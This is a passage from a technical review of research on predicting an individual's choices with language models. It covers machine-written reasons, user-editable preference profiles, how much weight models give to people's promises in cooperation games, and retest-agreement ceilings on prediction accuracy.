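The equation describes an ideal predictor that already makes full use of what it knows, which real predictors don't. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that she wanted a university early in the alphabet. A standard statistical model treats class size and alphabetical position as equally plausible causes. A language model has learned from its training text which differences people usually care about, and writing a reason may help it use that knowledge in its prediction, much as a better population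 prior would. This could explain why machine-written reasons helped GPT-4 in the survey pilot by Joshi and colleagues.

### Profiles written from past choices

A model can also summarise a person's whole history in a profile and predict from that. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model turns examples of a person's ratings into a description of her values. The profiles kept at least 70% of the information in the examples that helped to predict her ratings, and they were more informative than demographic facts. Up to 30% of that information was lost, but the person can read the description and dispute it.

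A model's first guess about a person may be wrong, so it helps to check guesses against known choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes such checks in how it builds a user's profile. A model reasons about why the user preferred certain responses, then writes a profile based on that reasoning. It also selects the user's most informative past interactions. The profile and these interactions go into a reward model's prompt.

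Checking removes reasons that contradict a person's past choices, but not wrong reasons that happen to fit them. Suppose a model tests each guess on four choices between two options and keeps any guess that predicts all four. A guess that predicts no better than chance passes one time in 16. If the model tries ten such guesses, and they pass or fail independently, at least one passes 48% of the time. The check is therefore weakest when there are few past choices, which is also when an assistant most needs help.

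### Do guessed reasons match the person's own?

*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written reasons with people's own in 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The users had explained why they wrote particular messages. One model guessed the reason for each message, and another scored the guess from 1 to 5 against the user's explanation. In 60.9% of cases the guess scored 4 or 5, meaning it captured the core of the reason, and in the rest it missed or distorted the core.

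Two graduate students also checked 200 outputs of the same procedure on other data. They judged whether the evidence supported the reasons and whether the explanations made sense, and approved 98%. The two tests used different material, but the gap between 98% and 60.9% suggests that a reason can fit the record well without being the person's own. It is unclear how good 60.9% is, because the researchers did not test how often a generic guess would have matched.

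The study's main purpose was to improve personalised writing. A model explained why each of 66,018 responses suited its user, giving 186,253 reasons in total. The researchers grouped similar reasons and merged the groups into 13 general factors, such as whether a response fits the user's existing knowledge or respects practical constraints like time and budget. For each new request, their method picks the relevant factors and adds them to the prompt along with the user's history.

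The table shows results on personal questions that the researchers had not used to build the factors. An automated judge scored how well each answer covered what the user cared about.

| Model | History only | History and factors invented for the request | History and factors picked from the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.575 | 0.518 | 0.614 |
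| Qwen3 8B | 0.416 | 0.368 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.445 | 0.400 | 0.511 |

All four models did worse with factors they invented themselves than with the history alone. The prepared factors helped, but they are the same for everyone, so only the selection is personal. Su and colleagues also tried picking the same number of factors at random. For Qwen3 8B, this gave between a third and two-thirds of the full method's improvement over history alone, depending on the topic. For Gemma 3 4B, it gave between 73% and 90%. Much of the benefit therefore came from a general reminder of what makes an answer suit someone, and less from working out what mattered to a particular user. The scores also measure the quality of answers, not how well a model predicts a person's choices.

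A model can also be trained to write better reasons. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compare two texts with a sample of an author's writing, explain which was closer in style, and score both. A larger model wrote example explanations with scores, and the researchers kept those that scored the right text higher. They fine-tuned the reward model on these examples, then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was one point each time the model scored the right text higher.

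| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | News articles | Emails and essays | Kinds of writing not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 86.1% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7% | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| Both | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

These are large gains, but the researchers did not train a version on the same pairs without explanations, so the gains could come mostly from practice at the task. Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times larger, scored about 94% with no special training. The task is also to recognise an author's style, and the experiments with annotators showed that recognising a person is different from predicting her choices.

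### Reasons that the person can correct

If a model proposes that someone loves action films and she changes this to "indifferent", her correction gives the predictor a fact that was not in her choice history. Wojtowicz and colleagues built their method, "weights to words", around such corrections.

The method starts by turning each option's description into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. A logistic choice model would normally need a weight for each number, far more than it could estimate from 20 choices. The method therefore looks for a small set of dimensions, each with a name that people can understand:

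1. It takes 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option, which makes 1,000 reasons in all.
3. The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into named dimensions. For films, one of them is "emotional depth", which runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options and judges which one ranks higher. A logistic model turns these judgments into a score for every option.
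5. A regression finds the direction in the space of embeddings that best reproduces the scores.

The dimensions come from the language model's general knowledge of why people might choose one option over another, and none of these steps uses anyone's actual choices.

Let V be the table of directions, with one column for each dimension, and δₜ the difference between the embeddings of the two options in choice t. Then

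uₜ = Vᵀδₜ

gives the difference between the options on each named dimension. In the experiments there were ten dimensions, so the model had ten weights to estimate for each person.

After each choice, the person sees proposed statements about the three dimensions on which the options differed most, relative to each dimension's usual range. For films, the statements have five levels: she prefers to skip something, isn't into it, is indifferent to it, likes it or loves it. The proposed level depends on the option she just picked. In one version of the method she can only keep or remove each statement, while in the other she can change it to any of the five levels.

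Each level has a numerical value, with zero for "indifferent". The average of these values gives a prior for her weight on dimension k:

θ̄ₖ = (1 / Tₖ) × the sum of the values she left in place

Tₖ is the number of times she received a statement about that dimension, and a removed statement counts as zero. Suppose the values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model proposes "love", "love", "like" and "like" for action after four choices. If she accepts all four, the average is 1.5. If she changes one "love" and one "like" to "indifferent", the average is (2 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

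The method then rescales the ten averages together so that they are about as large overall as the weights estimated from her choices alone. The final weights are the θ that minimises

−Σₜ log σ(sₜ uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here sₜ is 1 if she chose the first option and −1 if she chose the second. The first term is the log loss on her past choices. The second penalizes large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards her edited statements. μ sets how strongly the edits affect the weights. At μ = 0 they have no effect, which gives the choices-only baseline.

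For example, suppose someone chooses four times between two films that differ only by one unit of action, and picks the one with more action three times. With λ = 0 and no edits, the predicted chance that she picks the one with more action next time is 0.75. If her edited statements about action average zero, the prediction falls to 0.73 with μ = 0.1 and to 0.62 with μ = 1.

### What the corrections added

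Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was "more ethical or understandable". In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each participant made 20 choices and was randomly assigned to one of three equal groups. The first group only made choices, the second could keep or remove the model's statements, and the third could change the statements' level.

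The researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The "live" columns use the values of μ and λ in use during the experiment, and the "tuned" columns use values chosen afterwards by testing them on other participants.

| Change to the predictor | Dilemmas, tuned | Films, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
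| Ten named dimensions in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 | −0.7 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Adding edits on five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

After tuning, edits produced statistically significant gains in three of the four comparisons. With the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain was significant. Those settings gave the edits a lot of weight, with μ at 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, while tuning on the dilemmas nearly always produced a μ between 0.01 and 1. People's edits therefore seem to help when the predictor gives them only a little weight. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set μ for any new kind of choice.

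As the theory of stated reasons predicts, the edits helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and their advantage faded as the number of choices approached 20.

The experiments compared edited statements with no statements, but they lacked an important control, which is to use the proposed statements unedited. Someone who accepted every statement would add no new fact, but the third term would still change her estimated weights, because averaging the proposals is another way of estimating them from her choices. With so few choices, that alone might improve the predictions, so the experiments can't separate this effect from the value of the edits. Adding the control would not require new participants, since the proposals follow automatically from the choices. The paper also describes the prior as an average over all of a person's choices. If that average included edits attached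 to the held-out choice, they would reveal part of the answer.

Simulations suggest that real people's corrections helped less than they could have. Wojtowicz and colleagues created artificial participants who knew their own preferences and made a mistake in one response out of ten. With the live settings, keep-or-remove edits raised accuracy on dilemmas from 59.0% to 62.7%, a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for real people. Edits on five levels added 5.7 points, compared with 1.1 for real people. Each simulated group had only 50 members, but we would expect this difference if people are often unsure of their own reasons.

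The gains of 8.1 and 6.8 points from the named dimensions should also be interpreted cautiously, because they were measured against ten random dimensions, which are a weak alternative. The researchers made a harder comparison with *principal components*, the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between options. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and dilemma choices somewhat worse. The main advantage of naming the dimensions may therefore be that people can read and correct them.

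In the keep-or-remove group for films, people clearly preferred the profile that included their edits and rated its predictions as more accurate, although the edits had not improved accuracy. Part of the appeal may have been that they recognised their own changes. An assistant that asks the traveller whether its description of her is right should not take a yes as proof that it can predict her bookings.

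### Earlier ways of correcting features

Letting people correct a system's reasons predates "weights to words". *Explainable Active Learning for Preference Elicitation* (Cantürk and Aydoğan, 2023) used this idea to recommend recipes to new users. The system predicts whether a user will like a recipe and labels its features, such as onions or a high fat content, as positive, negative or ineffective. The user corrects the labels. For each feature she calls positive or negative, the system creates an imaginary recipe with only that feature, marks it as liked or disliked, and trains on it along with her real ratings. It ignores the features she calls ineffective.

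This is simple and works with almost any prediction model, but it turns each correction into a general rule. If a user marks onions as negative because they spoil one dessert, the system applies that dislike to every recipe. A single correction has less lasting effect in Wojtowicz and colleagues' average, because later corrections on the same dimension can outweigh it. But their participants could correct only ten broad dimensions, while the recipe data included 288 ingredients.

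*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also learns from the features that people leave out. People compare two options and say which features they prefer, and the method treats the features they mention as a sign of what matters to them. It then creates extra training examples by changing the features that don't seem to matter. If the traveller says she took a flight for its price, for instance, the system could change the airline and assume she would still take it. The paper reports that feature preferences help a model learn accurate reward functions from fewer examples.

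The extra examples rely on the assumption that features a person doesn't mention didn't affect the choice. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the far right never mentioned position, so a system that made this assumption would have wrongly concluded that position was irrelevant. Swapping features is also harder in text, where changing one quality of a response tends to change others.

### Does a good prediction show that the explanation is right?

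If a model explains a choice and predicts it well, it is natural to credit the explanation. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Qwen2.5 7B, to do both. The data came from more than 14,000 choices between gambles. In one, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble that paid $25 with a 90% chance and $92 with a 10% chance, and about 71% took the gamble. The model reasoned step by step, then predicted what share of people would pick each option. The closer its prediction was to the real share, the larger its reward.

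Training reduced the model's typical error on new problems from about 26 percentage points to 12. Its reasoning came to refer mostly to expected value (the average payout) and people's dislike of risk. But two versions trained to predict without reasoning had the same typical error, so writing explanations had not improved the predictions.

The researchers then tested whether the reasoning influenced the predictions. They removed the final answer from the trained model's output and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose typical error fell from 26 points to 15. When the trained model had to continue from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 12 points to 26. The text evidently affected the predictions, though some of it may have hinted at the answer, for example by saying that most people would prefer the gamble.

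Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that such results still fall short of explaining human decisions. A model can predict choices from patterns in the data and then attach familiar psychological terms to its prediction. Its reasoning might even reflect how the model reached its answer without reflecting how people reached theirs. Wang would credit a model with an explanation only if researchers

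- state what the explanation is about, such as a particular rule or a sensitivity to losses;
- show that a system which merely predicts and then makes up a story would fail the same test;
- use evidence suited to the claim, such as eye movements for a claim about attention;
- limit the conclusion to the people and tasks they tested.

Researchers could test a model-generated explanation, such as that people chose a gamble because they fear losses, by presenting the same payouts as gains or as losses and checking whether choices change as the explanation implies.

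One test Wang suggests is to use artificial choices whose cause is known, and Zhu and colleagues had already run such an experiment. They replaced the human data with choices that depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had, so that simpler gambles were more popular whatever they paid. The model learned to predict these choices to within about 3 points on average, yet complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the causes mentioned in its reasoning. Some of the causes ranked higher may have been complexity under other names, and the researchers attribute the low ranking to a prompt that still asked the model to explain human behaviour. Even so, the model predicted the choices nearly perfectly while often citing causes that had played no part, which strongly supports Wang's position.

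Wang also discusses the objections that some scientists value accurate prediction more than a correct account of the mechanism, and that people's explanations of their own choices are unreliable too. Wang accepts both points but replies that neither turns a prediction into an explanation. As with inferred preferences, the dispute matters most when an assistant faces a new situation. Suppose a model has noticed that the traveller avoids connecting flights and writes that she is afraid of missing the second plane. If that is right, a longer stop between flights should make a connection more acceptable to her, but if she wants to arrive sooner, it should make the connection less acceptable. An assistant that relied on the wrong explanation would recommend the flights she least wants.

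## What happens when words and choices disagree?

A traveller may write that she is trying to spend less, although she has nearly always booked the expensive, fast flight. An assistant has to decide how far her words should change its prediction of what she will book next. The most detailed evidence comes from a game in which people made promises, and language models gave those promises far too much weight. But the players had a motive to mislead, which a traveller explaining a booking to her own assistant usually lacks.

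### Promises in a cooperation game

In the game that Zhang and colleagues studied, a player and an AI agent could chat before each round, and then each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got nothing. A player therefore earned the most by persuading the agent to cooperate, for instance by promising to do the same, and then defecting. The 42 players, all from a Chinese university, played six rounds with each of five agents, for a total of 1,260 rounds.

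Eight open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, then predicted the decisions in each player's second to fifth games. They answered without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how well they separated cooperation from defection.

| What the models received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both sides' earlier decisions | 0.80 |
| The dialogue, including the current round's | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.79 |
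| Only the dialogue from the player's other games | 0.61 |

The dialogue contained some information, since even conversations with other agents predicted decisions a little better than chance. But adding the dialogue to the earlier decisions did not detectably improve predictions, while adding the earlier decisions to the dialogue improved them in all 12 comparisons.

The models' accuracy shows how they used the players' announcements. The accuracy figures cover the 646 rounds in which the player announced a decision. They compare predictions based on earlier decisions in the current game with predictions that also used the current round's dialogue.

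| Rounds | Number | Accuracy from decisions | Accuracy with dialogue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player kept her word | 470 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Player broke her word | 176 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All | 646 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Given the dialogue, the models made about 90 more correct predictions in rounds where players kept their word and about 85 fewer in rounds where they broke it. The models nearly always predicted that a player would do what she had announced, including in 83% of the rounds in which she did the opposite.

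In 53 of these rounds, the announcement conflicted with the player's record because she announced a choice she had not made before in that game. The models estimated an average chance of 13% that she would keep her word when they saw only her earlier decisions, and 69% when they had the dialogue. Players actually kept their word in 40% of these rounds, so the announcements justified raising the estimate, but only by about half as much as the models did. The 53 rounds came from only 20 players, and the true rate at which players keep their word in such rounds could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

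The researchers also took rounds in which the player had not announced a decision and added one sentence in which she announced one. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.98 when the sentence matched what she went on to do, and fell to 0.08 when it stated the opposite.

In a logistic model fitted to the players' real decisions, a promise to cooperate raised the log-odds of cooperation, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.67, while having cooperated in the previous round raised them by 1.91. A promise therefore deserved about a third as much weight as the previous decision. In the language models' predictions, however, the added promise had on average 1.34 times the effect of the previous decision.

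Suppose a player who has just defected would cooperate next with a probability of 0.25 if she said nothing. With the weights from real behaviour, a promise raises this to 0.39. A model that weighed her last decision correctly but gave the promise 1.34 times as much weight as that decision would predict 0.81. The model's ratio of promise weight to decision weight is not perfectly comparable with the ratio for people, because the first measures the effect of editing a prompt and the second measures a correlation in people's behaviour.

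### Do people judge promises any better?

People also overestimate how often others keep their promises. Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, had 93 students read 80 handwritten messages from another game, in which one player could try to win a second player's trust. The students were paid for correctly guessing whether the writers had then cooperated. On average, they expected writers to keep 71% of their promises, but writers kept only 58%. The students correctly trusted promises more than empty talk but could not tell which promises the writers would keep.

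The students also trusted longer promises more, although length was no sign of honesty. Writers kept only 32% of the promises that mentioned money, compared with about 73% of the others, yet the students trusted both kinds equally. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating a long, fluent note as more reliable than a short one.

Even a newer model can have trouble predicting broken promises. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same conversations from three games. GPT-5 predicted the players' actions more accurately, but almost all of its advantage came from rounds in which players cooperated. Both GPT-5 and the forecasters had difficulty predicting defection.

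How far to trust a statement may also depend on whether it is a promise or a threat. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people who played repeated cooperation games. Most of these people played against GPT-5.2. Speakers followed through on 94% to 98% of conditional promises to cooperate, but only half of their threats to punish a partner who defected.

These figures combine human and AI speakers, and the AI made most of the statements. For example, only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises made before play began came from people. The results are therefore weak evidence about how reliable people's promises and threats are.

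All of these are statements of intent rather than reasons for past choices, and many were made to influence another player. The games are good evidence that language models can take words too literally, but a model that learned how much weight to give a promise in a game could still give quite the wrong weight to the traveller's notes.

### Conversations about something else

Much of what people say to an assistant is not directly related to their next decision. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether such talk helps predict decisions. In the study, 1,648 people answered a chatbot's questions about subjects like music, then faced one of six standard decision problems, such as choosing between public transport and a car for a ten-mile trip. GPT-4.1 predicted each choice from demographic facts,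 with or without the conversation.

The conversation raised accuracy from 47% to 63% on the transport problem and from 62% to 76% on an investment problem. On the other four problems, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to three points. When the researchers replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the gains apparently came from the chatbot's side of the conversation or the format of the prompt, not from anything the person had said.

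Pilli and Nallur deliberately chose topics unrelated to the decisions, so people's replies were unlikely to be useful. A traveller's chat about music probably wouldn't help predict her flights either, but the experiment doesn't show that a note about flights would be useless.

### Eight choices or a written profile?

Words and choices can also disagree when nobody has a motive to mislead. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no overall effect on their 750 choices. Weights based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

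*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in a working system for predicting which AI-generated app screens a person would like. Twenty people with some experience of interface design each judged the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two participants agreed on about 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random answers, so there was plenty of individual taste to learn.

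Their method describes a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. It works like the Bayesian example with three kinds of traveller, except that the earlier participants take the place of the three kinds:

1. Every earlier participant starts with the same weight.
2. The system shows the new user a pair of screens, picked for its expected information gain, and she chooses one.
3. Bayes' rule raises the weights of participants who would probably have made the same choice and lowers the others.
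4. After eight choices, the system predicts her view of a new pair by finding the 100 most similar pairs in the data and averaging the earlier participants' answers, using her weights.

The researchers tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user. The table compares the method with some alternatives.

| Predictor | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Mixture of earlier participants, before any choices | 61.1% |
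| The same, after eight choices | 62.1% |
| Best alternative (a recommender method using visual features), after eight choices | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with the eight choices in its prompt | 56.8% |
| The same, after first writing a profile from the choices | 58.0% |

Eight choices added just 0.9 points to what the system could already predict from other people's taste. They may have added nothing, because the test covered only 2,400 predictions and, by the rough calculation given earlier, reliably detecting a one-point gain would take nearly five times as many.

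The online test gave a more favourable result. Twelve new users made the eight choices and described the interfaces they liked, typically in about 28 words. For each of 20 requests, GPT-5.2 generated 16 candidate screens from a user's written profile. One system then selected a screen using the user's eight choices, and another had GPT-5.2 select one using the written profile. Users compared these two screens with each other and with screens from two simpler systems. The table shows how often each system won across all its comparisons.

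| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Profile used to generate screens, choices used to select one | 60.4% |
| Profile used to generate screens and to select one | 50.9% |
| Profile used to generate one screen | 47.5% |
| No information about the user | 41.3% |

The profiles left out trade-offs that the choices revealed. Some users who said they liked minimal designs chose denser screens when the extra information made browsing easier. Others wanted expressive designs but rejected screens with weak contrast.

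But besides the new user's eight choices, the choice-based system drew on thousands of judgments from the earlier participants, which the profile-based system did not have. In the first test, those judgments gave the method nearly all its accuracy before the user had chosen anything. They may also account for nearly all of its lead in the online test, but that test did not include a version without the new user's choices, which would have shown how much of the lead remained. The choice-based system also beat the profile-based one on only 12 of the 20 requests. And because a profile is a general self-description, even a decisive result would not show whether reasons for particular choices help.

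### What does a reason cost?

Peng, Bigham and Wu also invited the participants back to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had divided the group most evenly, and 13 accepted. For each pair, they saw their earlier choice, wrote at least two or three sentences about it and could change their minds. They gave 1,378 reasons in total and changed about 7% of their choices, perhaps because writing made them reconsider or because people are not perfectly consistent anyway.

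People often mentioned the same considerations in their reasons, such as a screen's readability versus its polish, or its simplicity versus its completeness. The researchers measured how strongly each person leaned towards one side of each pair in her explanations, then checked whether she leaned the same way on a different set of screens. The correlation was 0.92 for readability versus polish and 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness. People's explanations were therefore consistent, at least among those who mentioned these considerations often enough to measure. However, the researchers did not give the reasons to any predictor, so it is unclear whether doing so would have improved its accuracy.

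The study does make it possible to estimate how much of a person's time a reason takes. Participants spent between 2.5 and 4 hours on the 600 choices, and between 3.5 and 5 hours on the 106 reasons:

- one choice took 9,000 / 600 = 15 seconds to 14,400 / 600 = 24 seconds;
- one reason took 12,600 / 106 = 119 seconds to 18,000 / 106 = 170 seconds, or roughly two to three minutes.

Writing one reason took about as long as making five to eleven choices, so asking for a reason is worthwhile only if it improves later predictions more than that many extra choices would.

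Whether a stated reason improves predictions more than additional choices do depends on the task. For app screens, eight choices improved accuracy by less than a point, so even a slightly useful reason could help more. In the simulated flight task, four more choices raised an exact Bayesian learner's accuracy from 58% to 81%, and few reasons could help that much.

The estimate applies to careful explanations of difficult choices, and it includes the time people spent looking at the screens again. A traveller can type "it was cheaper" in a few seconds, and that might be quicker than comparing two more flights. Her ordinary bookings take no extra time, because she has to make them anyway. The time difference between explaining and choosing matters when an assistant interrupts her for more information and must decide whether to ask for a reason or another choice.

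### Weighting words by their track record

An assistant can decide how much to trust a person's words by checking how often they have matched her actions. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding to the prompt a short record of what the player had announced and then done in each earlier round of the game. For the 53 announcements that conflicted with earlier decisions, the record lowered the predicted chance that the player would keep her word from 69% to 40%, which matched the actual rate.

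The record helped less in other cases. After a player had broken her word, she cooperated 29% of the time. The models predicted 60% without any earlier dialogue, 49% with the earlier dialogue and 40% with the record. When an announcement agreed with the player's earlier decisions, players kept their word in 73% of rounds, but the models predicted 90%, and the record changed that prediction by less than five points.

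Research on robots supports the same approach. Jeon and colleagues' formula, described earlier, includes a number, β, for how reliably people pick the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) recommends estimating β from data for each kind of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, instead of assuming one value for all. Estimating β separately improved what the system learned about people's preferences, while overestimating people's reliability could seriously harm that learning. A model could also use separate values of β for notes and bookings.

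Simply counting how often words and actions match would be misleading. Players in the cooperation game kept 74% of their promises to cooperate, but they cooperated in 64.5% of all rounds. Measuring the value of words requires cases where the words and the choice history lead to different predictions.

Suppose the traveller regularly chooses between two flights. Before each booking, the assistant makes one prediction from her past choices and another from her notes. Whenever the two differ, exactly one is right. If the notes have been right in k of n such cases, the assistant can estimate the chance that they will be right next time as

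(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Here a and b represent what the assistant knows about other people, as if it had already seen notes be right a times and wrong b times. Nobody has measured how often travellers' notes are right, so the example uses the 40% from the cooperation game and sets a = 2 and b = 3.

| The traveller's record when notes and choices disagreed | Estimated chance that her notes are right next time |
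|---|---|
| No disagreements yet | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Notes right once out of once | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Notes right four times out of five | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Notes never right in five times | 2/10 = 0.20 |

The assistant should follow her notes when the estimate is above 0.50 and her past choices when it is below. If the two predictions differ on 15% of bookings, the assistant will need about 33 bookings to see five disagreements, and a history of eight bookings will contain only one or two. The estimate will therefore depend mostly on other people's records at first. An assistant with many users could learn faster by pooling their records for each kind of remark, such as notes about price or comfort.

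The assistant must also count only the choices to which a note applies. If the traveller wrote that she took a fast flight because she had a meeting at nine, taking a slow flight on a free day does not contradict her note. One score per person will not always be enough, because how well someone's words match their choices can depend on whom they are addressing. Players in the cooperation game did what they had announced 82% of the time with the agent that had an agreeable personality, but only 68% of the time with the extraverted one. Similarly, a traveller might write more honest notes for herself than for an employer who pays for her flights.

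An assistant should not ignore a person's request just because her past choices have differed from what she said. If the traveller asks for the cheap flight, the assistant should not book the expensive one, even if she has changed her mind before. Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems get a person's authorisation separately from any forecast of what she will do, and let her revise her choice.

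## How predictable is one person from a small history?

Even an assistant that gave the right weight to the traveller's notes and bookings would sometimes guess wrong, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. *Retest agreement* is how often a person makes the same choice when asked the same question again.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a person chooses between two options and makes her usual choice with probability m, which is at least 0.5. No predictor can do better than to predict the usual choice every time, and that is right with probability m. If she faces the question twice and her second answer does not depend on her first, the two answers match with probability

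a = m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + (2m − 1)²) / 2

Solving for m gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Questions differ, so m may be close to 1 for some and close to 0.5 for others. The average of 2m − 1 can never exceed the square root of the average of (2m − 1)². If a now stands for the average agreement over many questions, then

best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A perfect predictor reaches this bound only if every question is equally uncertain. At the other extreme, the person always answers some questions the same way and tosses a coin for the rest, and the best possible accuracy is a. The true ceiling lies between a and the bound. For three options, such as three flights, the bound is, by the same argument, (1 + √(6a − 2)) / 3.

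In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 51, or 68%. With a = 0.68, the bound is (1 + √0.36) / 2 = 0.80.

That 80% bound is rough. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, which puts the bound between 69% and 88%. Both ranges should be wider because only ten people took part. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a disagreement, so agreement might have been higher if they had been forced to choose.

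When retested, people repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of those in which they had called it slightly better. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, which they describe as approaching the retest figure. But a model could be up to 85% accurate at that level of retest agreement, so theirs may have had much more room to improve than they suggest.

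Inconsistency also hides part of what stated reasons contribute. Suppose a predictor identifies the traveller's usual choice in a share r of decisions between two flights, and she makes her usual choice with probability m each time. The predictor's accuracy is then

rm + (1 − r)(1 − m) = (1 − m) + r(2m − 1)

If m is 0.8 and her notes raise r from 80% to 85%, accuracy rises only from 68% to 71%. A test would need almost three times as many decisions to detect this three-point gain in accuracy as it would to detect the five-point gain in knowledge of her preferences directly.

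### How often people repeat their choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people judged the same six pairs of patients twice per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested ones.

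These percentages estimate m, not a. Allowing for differences between people, two answers from the same person to a contested case matched about 80% of the time. The formula then gives a bound of 89%, slightly above the 86% to 88% that a predictor would have scored by always giving each person's usual answer.

Experiments on gambles give similar figures. *Experience and rationality under risk* and *Ambiguity preferences for health* adjusted the options until people had almost no preference between them, then repeated a choice. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes* repeated choices between a likely small win and an unlikely large one. For survey answers, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 Americans answer the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*).

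| What people repeated | Same answer twice | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of chatbot responses | 68% | 80% |
| Gambles for money, near indifference | 71% | 82% |
| Gambles about health, near indifference | 76% | 86% |
| A likely small win against an unlikely large one | 79% | 88% |
| Contested kidney cases | about 80% | 89% |
| General Social Survey questions | 79.5% | 89% |

The survey questions had varying numbers of options, so the last row uses √a, a looser bound that holds for any number of options. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset behind the digital twins described earlier, reports a retest accuracy of 81.7%, but that figure includes partial credit for close numerical answers, so neither bound applies to it.

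Most of these questions were deliberately difficult. A traveller's bookings will include many easy choices, such as a direct flight that is also the cheapest, and she would make nearly all of those the same way again. A single ceiling on how predictable people are therefore means little without a description of the questions.

### Slips, close calls and changes of mind

A person may answer the same question differently because she made a mistake, because she hardly cares which option she gets, or because she now wants something else. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time, so mistakes that people noticed immediately were rare.

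Close calls were more common. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and found that answers to the contested cases varied most when those weights gave the two patients nearly equal value, as the logistic choice model predicts. The correlation between stability and the difference in value was 0.54. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

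Wrong predictions about close calls do a traveller little harm, because either flight suits her about equally well. Boerstler and colleagues point out that kidney patients are not indifferent to the choice between them, even if the person choosing is. They also note that close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one thing against another, though answers to them tend to be the least stable.

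The bound assumes that the person's chances of choosing each option stay the same, so it doesn't apply when she really changes her mind. Suppose a traveller would always make the same choices in the same circumstances, but she starts a new job between the two tests and then chooses differently on 20% of questions. Her retest agreement is 80%, but a predictor with information about the job could be right every time.

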